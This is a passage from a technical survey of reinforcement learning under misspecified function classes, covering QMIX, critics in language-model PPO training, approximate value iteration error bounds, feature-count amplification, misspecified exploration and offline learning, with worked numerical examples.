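
| | Second robot lifts | Second robot waits |
|---|---|---|
| First robot lifts | 8 | −12 |
| First robot waits | −12 | 0 |

The first robot should lift if the second lifts and wait if the second waits. But QMIX must assign one of these actions a higher value for the first robot alone, and the team's value for that action must then be at least as high as for the other, whatever the second robot does. QMIX therefore cannot represent this table, however large its networks are.

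The class can still express the best policy, because both robots could rank lifting higher. Whether it does so depends on the data. Suppose each robot lifts 20% of the time, independently of the other. Both then lift in 4% of cases, exactly one lifts in 32%, and both wait in 64%. The best least-squares fit for each possible ranking is:

| Ranking | Both lift | First lifts alone | Second lifts alone | Both wait | Mean squared error |
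|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both prefer lifting | 8 | −4 | −4 | −4 | 30.7 |
| Both prefer waiting | −9.8 | −9.8 | −9.8 | 0 | 14.2 |
| First prefers lifting, second waiting | −1.9 | −1.9 | −12 | −1.9 | 22.6 |

Swapping the robots in the last row gives the same error. The second row has the lowest error, so the robots wait and earn 0 instead of 8. If all four joint actions were equally common, the best fit would have both robots lift.

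*Weighted QMIX* (2020) keeps the same class but multiplies each squared error in this fit by a weight between 0 and 1 that favours the best joint action. If "both lift" has a weight of 1 and every other joint action has a weight of 0.1, the errors in the three rows become 3.1, 7.1 and 4.6, and the fit for the third ranking also changes. The first row now has the lowest error, so both robots lift. In this example, they do so whenever the weight for the other joint actions is below about 0.3.

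The repair corrects the policy and the highest value, which a backup from an earlier state would use. The other values remain wrong. Lifting alone gets −4 instead of −12, and waiting together gets −4 instead of 0. Setting the weights also requires knowing which joint action is best, so a learning agent has to estimate it, and a poor estimate can favour the wrong action. *Weighted QMIX* proves that the fitted value of the selected joint action is never below the value being fitted, whatever the weights. If that action is the best one, the two values are equal.

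*ConcaveQ* instead changes the model class by replacing the monotonic combination with a concave one. This can represent more tasks, but agents choosing their actions separately are no longer guaranteed to find the best joint action.

### Critics in language-model training

When reinforcement learning trains a language model to reason, the state is the prompt plus the text so far, and each action adds a token, which is a word or part of a word. The reward usually comes at the end, for example 1 if the final answer is correct and 0 otherwise. PPO trains a critic to estimate the chance of success from each unfinished text and uses these estimates to assign credit to individual tokens.

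An inaccurate critic does the most damage when its estimates replace the final reward. Without discounting, PPO credits a token with a sum of changes in estimated value, where a change k tokens later has weight λ^k. At λ = 0.95, a final reward 200 tokens later has a weight of only 0.00004, so early tokens learn almost entirely from the critic. At λ = 1, the intermediate estimates cancel, and the credit is the final reward minus the critic's estimate before the token. Errors in that estimate add noise but no bias, because it is a baseline that depends only on the state.

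*VinePPO* (2024) found that PPO's value network performs poorly on mathematical reasoning. It replaced the network with Monte Carlo estimates, which average the results of several continuations sampled from the same intermediate point, and consistently outperformed PPO on several mathematical tasks. These estimates are unbiased but require many extra continuations. If each continuation has a 50% chance of success, averaging 16 of them gives a standard error of 0.125.

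A way to drop the critic that takes less compute is to sample several answers to the same prompt and subtract their average reward from each answer's reward. If correct answers get a reward of 1, wrong ones get 0, and two of eight are correct, every token in a correct answer gets a credit of 0.75 and every token in a wrong one gets −0.25. This avoids the critic's errors but cannot identify the step that made an answer right or wrong.

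Several methods from 2026 repair or replace the critic:

| Method | Diagnosis | Change |
|---|---|---|
| *ProAct* (2026) | Too few samples on long tasks, so estimates are noisy | Low-variance Monte Carlo estimates |
| Shan, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Bringing Value Models Back* | Limited expressiveness, in part | The critic writes out its reasoning before giving a value |
| *T1* (2026) | Unstable critic training | Train the critic before the first policy update |
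| *TPPO* (2026) | The critic predicts each value independently | Train it to track how values change along the text |

The argument about expressiveness is plausible, because a critic judging an unfinished proof may have to work out whether the remaining steps can succeed, and an ordinary critic has only one pass through the network to do so. Shan and colleagues found that a critic that reasons first approximates values better, ranks them more reliably, and leads to better-trained language models. But their critic also uses more computation on each estimate and receives information that keeps it matched to the current policy, so the overall gain does not show how much of the original error was due to the model class.

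The evidence that training is part of the problem is clearer. *TPPO* uses the same final outcomes as PPO, with no extra continuations or step labels, and its estimates follow changes in value more accurately than PPO's. An ordinary critic must learn thousands of values from a single outcome per answer, so sampling error is also likely to be large.

*T1* trains an agent for long tasks in a computer terminal, using a critic as large as the policy network, with 122 billion parameters. It sets γ = λ = 1, so the critic's targets are observed returns with no bootstrapped estimates. *T1* still trains the critic for a full pass over a dataset before the first policy update. It compares this critic with one trained from a cold start, but the two runs used different datasets, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the early training.

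The direct fit described earlier could distinguish between the two explanations. A researcher would freeze the language model, estimate the success rate from many intermediate points by sampling continuations, and use ordinary regression to train two kinds of critic on these estimates with equal care. One would predict the value in a single pass, and the other would reason first. If adding training prompts stopped reducing the one-pass critic's error on new prompts but kept reducing the other's, the one-pass model class would be the likely cause.

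## Working out how much error a misspecified class can cause

Most classes remain misspecified even after a designer enlarges or reshapes them. To decide whether the remaining misspecification ε is acceptable, the designer needs to know how much it can reduce the return. The classical bound on this reduction grows so fast with the horizon that it often exceeds the largest possible return, and it can also grow with the number of features.

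### From an error per backup to lost return

For backups that take the max over actions, the inherent Bellman error, which is the worst distance between a backup and the class, is

ε = max over f in F of (min over g in F of ‖g − T f‖),

where the double bars stand for the largest error over all states and actions. Approximate value iteration repeatedly replaces its current function f with a member of F close to T f. If it always finds the closest member, each round adds an error of at most ε.

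In each round, an exact backup multiplies the distance from Q∗ by at most γ, and the fit then adds at most ε. After many rounds, the values can be off by as much as ε + γε + γ²ε + …, which is ε/(1 − γ).

Acting greedily on these values multiplies the error again. If every estimate is within δ of Q∗, the greedy action's true value can be 2δ below the best action's, because its estimate may be δ too high and the best action's δ too low. An agent that makes this mistake at every step loses 2δ/(1 − γ). *Learning with Good Feature Representations in Bandits and in RL* (Lattimore, Szepesvári and Weisz, 2019) credits this result to Singh and Yee. Setting δ = ε/(1 − γ) gives a loss of 2ε/(1 − γ)².

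The classical bound, 2γε/(1 − γ)², applies to value iteration on state values. The extra γ appears because the agent compares actions by their exact rewards plus the discounted values of the next states, so an error of δ in those values shifts each action's estimate by at most γδ. At γ = 0.99 and ε = 0.01 the bound is 198, which is uninformative if rewards lie between 0 and 1, because no policy can then lose more than 100.

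| γ | Largest possible value | Bound for ε = 0.01 | ε that guarantees a loss of at most 10% of the largest value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10 | 1.8 | 0.0056 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 198 | 0.0005 |
| 0.999 | 1,000 | 19,980 | 0.00005 |

### When the classical bound is tight

Scherrer and Lesner (2012), in *On the Use of Non-Stationary Policies for Stationary Infinite-Horizon Markov Decision Processes*, argue that the bound is tight. A chain of states numbered 1, 2, 3, ... shows how the loss arises. State 1 is absorbing and gives zero reward. From any other state, the agent can move down by one with zero reward, or stay and receive a negative reward. The optimal policy always moves down, so the true value of every state is zero.

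Value iteration starts with all estimates at zero, and round k adds an error of −ε at state k and +ε at state k + 1. Each backup carries the earlier errors one state up the chain, where the new errors add to them. After k rounds, the estimate for state k is too low by ε(1 − γ^k)/(1 − γ), and the estimate for state k + 1 is too high by the same amount.

Before the penalty, staying in state k + 1 therefore looks 2γε(1 − γ^k)/(1 − γ) better than moving. If the penalty equals this amount, the two actions tie, and an agent that breaks the tie by staying incurs the penalty at every step. With γ = 0.99, ε = 0.005 and k = 500, the penalty is 0.98 and the total discounted loss is 98. All the rewards fit in a range of width 1, so the largest possible loss is 1/(1 − γ) = 100.

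The mistake causes such a large loss because the agent repeats its last policy forever, whereas the policy from the round before would have moved down. Scherrer and Lesner show that the bound on the loss is much smaller for an agent that cycles through its most recent policies. For long cycles, this bound approaches 2γε/(1 − γ), which is 1.98 for ε = 0.01.

Most problems are much more favorable than this chain, where every error has the most harmful sign and moves each round to the state where it does the most damage. If errors of size ε had independent random signs along a sequence of backups, their discounted sum would typically be about ε/√(1 − γ²), or 7ε at γ = 0.99, instead of 100ε.

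The chain also needs actions whose true values are close. With ε = 0.01 and γ = 0.99, the Q-values are off by at most 1, so the agent never prefers an action more than 2 worse than the best one. If every inferior action is more than 2 worse, the greedy policy is optimal and the loss is zero. Finally, the bound uses the largest error anywhere, which may be in a state the agent never visits.

### How the number of features amplifies the error

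So far we have assumed that the agent finds the member of F with the smallest worst-case error. In practice it fits a sample by least squares, which can multiply that error by about √d for a linear class with d features.

An agent faces a single decision with no later states, where rewards are linear in d = 100 features up to an error of ε = 0.01. It tries 100 actions, each with a different feature equal to 1 and the rest equal to 0. The linear part of the reward is zero for every action, but misspecification adds 0.01 to the reward of each action tried. Least squares therefore gives every feature a weight of 0.01. For an action whose 100 features all equal 0.1, the agent predicts a reward of 100 × 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.1. The true reward is 0, so the prediction error is ε√d = 0.1, ten times the misspecification error.

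Lattimore and colleagues prove that an agent can always keep the amplification near this size by choosing its test actions well. Write a and b for the feature vectors of actions. Each test action a has a weight ρ(a), and G is the weighted sum of the matrices aaᵀ. If Δ_a is the misspecification at a, the error that it adds to the prediction for another action b is

Σ_a ρ(a) Δ_a (b·G⁻¹a).

Each Δ_a is at most ε. The average size of the terms b·G⁻¹a is at most the square root of their average square, which is √(b·G⁻¹b). A theorem by Kiefer and Wolfowitz guarantees that some choice of weights keeps b·G⁻¹b at most d for every action b, so the added error is at most ε√d.

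Lattimore and colleagues accept 2d in place of d so that about 4d log log d + 16 test actions are enough. The error, including the misspecification at b itself, is then at most ε(1 + √(2d)). For d = 100 and ε = 0.01 this is 0.15, so the action that looks best may be as much as 0.30 worse than the true best. The agent needs at most 627 tests, even if there are billions of actions.

### Can a better algorithm avoid the amplification?

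*Is a Good Representation Sufficient for Sample Efficient Reinforcement Learning?* (Du, Kakade and colleagues, 2019) proves a lower bound using a binary tree with H levels. One leaf gives a reward of 1 and everything else gives 0. The agent knows how its actions move it through the tree, but it must still try leaves until it finds the reward.

Du and colleagues then give each state a random unit feature vector φ. In high dimensions, these vectors are nearly perpendicular to each other. If θ is the feature vector of a state on the path to the reward, θ·φ equals 1 at that state and lies between −ε and ε at every other state on its level. With a separate θ for each level, the class therefore fits the optimal values to within ε wherever the reward is. The same features also approximate the values of every other policy.

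These features contain no information about where the reward is, so the agent still needs a number of episodes that grows exponentially with H or with dε². Du and colleagues add that almost any choice of features makes this tree hard, which they take as a sign that the problem may arise in practice.

Van Roy and Dong (2019), in *Comments on the Du-Kakade-Wang-Yang Lower Bounds*, replied that the construction needs many features. For n states and an error of ε, it uses at least 8 ln(n)/ε² features. A tree with 20 levels has about 1.05 million states, so the construction needs about 11,000 features for an error of 0.1. For an error of 0.01, it needs 1.1 million, which is more than one per state.

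The lower bound therefore applies when ε√d is large. If a few features achieve a small error, they must contain information about the rewards, and Van Roy and Dong prove that the agent can then learn efficiently. A simple sufficient condition for finding an action within 0.25 of the best is ε√d ≤ 0.01. The full condition in their theorem is somewhat looser, but it still does not reach the range of the lower bound, where ε√d is at least √(8 ln n).

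Lattimore and colleagues narrow the gap between the positive and negative results. An agent can learn efficiently if it accepts an error of order ε√d, but demanding much more accuracy can require exponentially many tests. Their formulas give the following numbers.

| | d = 100 | d = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Tests that some problems require for an action within 2ε of the best | 11 | 2 × 10¹³ |
| Accuracy that well-chosen tests guarantee | 30ε | 91ε |
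| Tests sufficient for that accuracy | 627 | about 7,750 |

The factor √d does not appear in ordinary regression, where the expected squared error on new data is of order d/n + ε² after n samples. The new data come from the same distribution as the training data, so large errors at rare points add little to this average. But a greedy agent picks the action with the highest prediction, which may be one of those rare points.

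With more than one decision, the error bound again depends on the horizon. Lattimore and colleagues study approximate policy iteration with a simulator that can start from any state and action. If the class approximates the Q-values of every policy to within ε, the final policy loses at most Cε√d/(1 − γ)², for a constant C. At d = 100, ε = 0.01 and γ = 0.99, the bound is 1,000 × C, while the largest possible value is 100. They believe no algorithm can improve the bound's dependence on the horizon.

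Even ε = 0 does not guarantee efficient learning. Du and colleagues left open whether an exactly linear Q∗ is enough, and Windows on Theory's *Towards a Theory of Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2021) describes later work that proves an exponential lower bound for that case. Du and colleagues also show that finding the best policy can take exponentially many episodes even when that policy is linear and clearly separates good actions from bad ones. An admissible optimal policy may therefore exist but be impossible to find efficiently without further assumptions or expert demonstrations.

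### Allowing for ε while exploring

Many exploring agents keep a set of functions compatible with the data and act on the most optimistic one. As data accumulate, the set shrinks around the function with the best fit. In a misspecified class, the set can become so narrow that it excludes the best approximation to the true values. The agent may then stop trying a good action because no remaining function gives that action a high value.

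The usual repair is to widen the confidence set. *Reinforcement Learning with General Value Function Approximation* (2020) changes only the set's radius in its algorithm. After k episodes of H steps, the squared errors of the best approximation can add up to kHε², so the radius needs an extra term of about √(kH) × ε. This term grows with the data, which stops the agent from becoming more certain than the class's approximation error justifies.

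This approach requires the error to be at most ε at every state and action. *On the Model-Misspecification in Reinforcement Learning* (Li and Yang, 2023) instead assumes a bound only on the average error over the steps of any single policy. Policy-gradient methods such as PC-PG already had guarantees under this kind of assumption, but they need fresh data for each policy. To reach accuracy α, the best of them needs a number of samples that grows as 1/α³, while value-based methods need 1/α².

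The weaker assumption is still demanding, because Li and Yang also limit the averages of the second, third and fourth powers of the error. Suppose the class is off by 1 in some states and exact elsewhere, and no policy spends more than 1% of its steps in the inaccurate states. The average error is then at most 0.01. The average fourth power is also at most 0.01, but the method has to use its fourth root, so ε = 0.32, about a third of the worst-case error of 1.

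Ignoring constants and logarithms, their value-based algorithm has a total loss over K episodes of at most

√(DH³) × Kε + √(D²KH³).

D is the eluder dimension, which measures how many observations can be surprising given the earlier ones. For a linear class, it is roughly the number of features. As K grows, the second term becomes negligible per episode, while the first stays at √(DH³) × ε. With D = 100 and ε = 0.01, the first term is about 3 out of a possible 10 for episodes of 10 steps, and 100 out of a possible 100 for episodes of 100 steps.

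### Penalties for leaving a reference policy

*Online KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation under Misspecification* (2026) obtains a bound in which ε is squared. The agent maximizes its reward minus a penalty, which is 1/η times the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence of its policy from a reference policy. The divergence measures how much the two policies' action probabilities differ. Developers use KL penalties when they train language models on human feedback. The best policy's action probabilities are the reference probabilities multiplied by e^{ηQ} and rescaled to add up to 1.

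The algorithm in *Online KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation under Misspecification* adds ε to the exploration bonus at every step. Misspecification then contributes about ηH³ε² per episode to the bound on the loss.

The square appears because this policy changes smoothly with the values. Suppose two actions are equally good and equally likely under the reference policy, but their estimates are off by +ε and −ε. The agent shifts its probabilities slightly and loses about ηε²/2, which is 0.00005 for η = 1 and ε = 0.01. A greedy agent would always take the action with the higher estimate, and it could lose almost 0.02 if the true values differed by just under 2ε.

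This loss is relative to the best policy under the penalty, which may earn less reward than the best policy overall. If the reference policy picks among A actions at random, that shortfall is at most H log(A)/η per episode. A larger η reduces the shortfall but increases the loss from misspecification. The sum of the two bounds is smallest at η = √(log A)/(Hε), where it equals 2H²ε√(log A). For an agent judged on reward alone, the bound is therefore linear in ε again.

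### Starting from an inaccurate pre-trained value function

An agent may start with a value function learned earlier, from old data or in a slightly different environment. *Provably Efficient Offline-to-Online Value Adaptation with General Function Approximation* (Li and Zhang, 2026) distinguishes errors in this old function from misspecification of the class. The class can still represent the new values, so the agent could ignore the old function and learn from scratch.

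A pre-trained function close to Q∗ everywhere may save no data. If its error is at most τ and the agent needs an accuracy α well below τ, some problems with d features and horizon H provably require on the order of H³d²/α² episodes, as many as learning from scratch.

The old function does help if, wherever it differs from Q∗, it differs by at least β, as Li and Zhang assume. Their algorithm keeps an upper and a lower bound on each Q-value. If both bounds are within β/2 of the old value, the true value is too, so the old value must be exact and the agent can use it. Otherwise the agent explores as usual. When high accuracy is required, this reduces the data needed to an amount roughly proportional to how often a policy can visit states and actions where the old function is wrong.

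Pre-trained values are rarely exact. If the "right" ones are off by up to τ, with τ no larger than β/2, the bound grows by about Hτ per episode. With H = 100 and τ = 0.01, that is about 1 per episode out of a possible 100, before logarithmic factors. The algorithm does not need τ as an input, because it moves any old value that falls outside the current bounds to the nearest bound. This mild dependence on τ assumes that the online class is Bellman complete, so it does not carry over to a class that cannot represent the backups.

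In a small linear test problem, the method reduced total loss during learning by 15.6% compared with the same kind of algorithm without a pre-trained function. On simulated maze tasks, a neural-network version scored at least as well as the methods it was compared with.

### When ε is unknown

All the widened confidence sets need a value for ε, which designers seldom know. If the value is too small, the set may exclude the best function. If it is too large, the agent keeps exploring actions it could have ruled out.

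Li and Yang let the agent search for a suitable value:

1. Run the algorithm for one episode with a guess of ε = 1.
2. Halve the guess and run the algorithm for four times as many episodes.
3. Estimate the average return of the resulting policies and compare it with the previous estimate.
4. If the two differ by more than a constant times the current guess, go back to the earlier policy and keep it. Otherwise return to step 2.

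While the guess is above the true ε, the guarantee holds and successive returns stay close together. Once the guess is too small, the policies may get worse, and the search then stops because of the change in return. If they don't get worse, continuing does no harm. For a true ε of 0.02, the guesses from 1 down to 0.031 are all safe and take 1,365 episodes in total.

The procedure's total loss is of the same order as that of an algorithm that is given ε. But the constant in step 4 depends on the complexity of the class and the episode length, and its theoretical value may be too large to detect a realistic decline. The KL-regularized method can use the same search.

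In some problems, such as repeated single decisions with a fixed set of actions, the agent needs no search. For this setting, Lattimore and colleagues give an algorithm that tests actions in rounds and eliminates those that look clearly inferior. It works without knowing ε, but its misspecification term has an extra logarithmic factor.

### Barriers for fixed datasets

An agent that learns from a fixed dataset cannot use this search because it cannot run its policies to see whether their returns decline. It also cannot visit the states where its estimates look suspiciously high.

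In *Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Foster, Krishnamurthy and colleagues (2021) proved that even if the class contains the true value function (realizability) and the data cover the states and actions that every policy visits, any algorithm may need a number of samples that grows with the number of states, or exponentially with other quantities. Avoiding this requires a stronger condition, such as Bellman completeness or more restrictive coverage.

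When completeness holds only approximately, the loss can shrink slowly as the class improves. In *The Role of Inherent Bellman Error in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Golowich and Moitra give an efficient algorithm for linear classes that competes with any policy the data cover well. Its loss grows with √ε, where ε is the inherent Bellman error, and they prove that no algorithm can improve this rate. Reducing ε from 0.01 to 0.0001 therefore shrinks the misspecification term by a factor of 10, compared with 100 under a linear bound.

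A mismatch between the data and the policy can amplify ε further. Amortila, Cao and Krishnamurthy (2024) analyse this effect in *Mitigating Covariate Shift in Misspecified Regression with Applications to Reinforcement Learning*. Suppose the class contains two functions, one off by 0.01 everywhere and the other exact on 99% of the data but off by 0.1 on the remaining 1%. Both have a mean squared error of 0.0001, so least squares may pick either. If the learned policy visits only that 1%, the second function's error is ten times the first's.

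Their remedy compares two functions only at the points where they differ by more than a threshold. A threshold of 0.03 excludes the 99%, where the functions differ by only 0.01. The method then selects the first function, and the error stays at 0.01 whichever points the policy visits. They prove that this kind of regression avoids the amplification and use it to derive new guarantees for reinforcement learning.

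Importance sampling does not use value functions, so a misspecified class cannot bias it. The number of samples it needs depends on how far the new policy departs from the logged one. In the bound given by Jiang and Xie, this number grows with C^H, where H is the number of steps and the new policy is at most C times as likely as the logged one to choose any action. For 100 steps, this factor is about 10³⁰ at C = 2 but only 2.7 at C = 1.01. A designer who doubts the model class can therefore still use importance sampling to evaluate small changes to the logged policy.

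### Worst-case bounds and observed performance

The bounds overstate the loss in most problems, but the factors in them are real causes of it. Experiments on long chains of backups, such as the combination-lock test of Park and colleagues, support the theory's prediction that error grows with the horizon.

The number of features is a less reliable warning sign. Du and colleagues note that the last layer of a modern network is often wide, which makes d large and their lower bound relevant. Their hard examples use features that carry no information about the reward, whereas training usually produces informative ones. A layer with 512 features gives √d ≈ 23, but the actual amplification depends on the features and the data.

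For a particular policy, the designer can replace the worst case with an average over the states the policy visits. An action's shortfall is how far its true value lies below that of the best action. The policy's expected loss is the average shortfall of its chosen actions divided by 1 − γ, where a visit t steps after the start has weight proportional to γ^t. Suppose γ = 0.99 and all Q-values are within 1 of the truth, so no shortfall can exceed 2. The worst-case loss is 2/0.01 = 200. If the agent picks an inferior action on only 5% of these weighted visits, the loss is at most 0.05 × 2/0.01 = 10.

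Measuring that 5% requires knowing which action is best, so outside small test problems the designer has to estimate the figure. With a simulator, the designer can sample states from the policy's own runs, try each action there, and then follow the best available policy. This reveals mistakes relative to the best available policy, but it can miss improvements that require changing several actions in a row.
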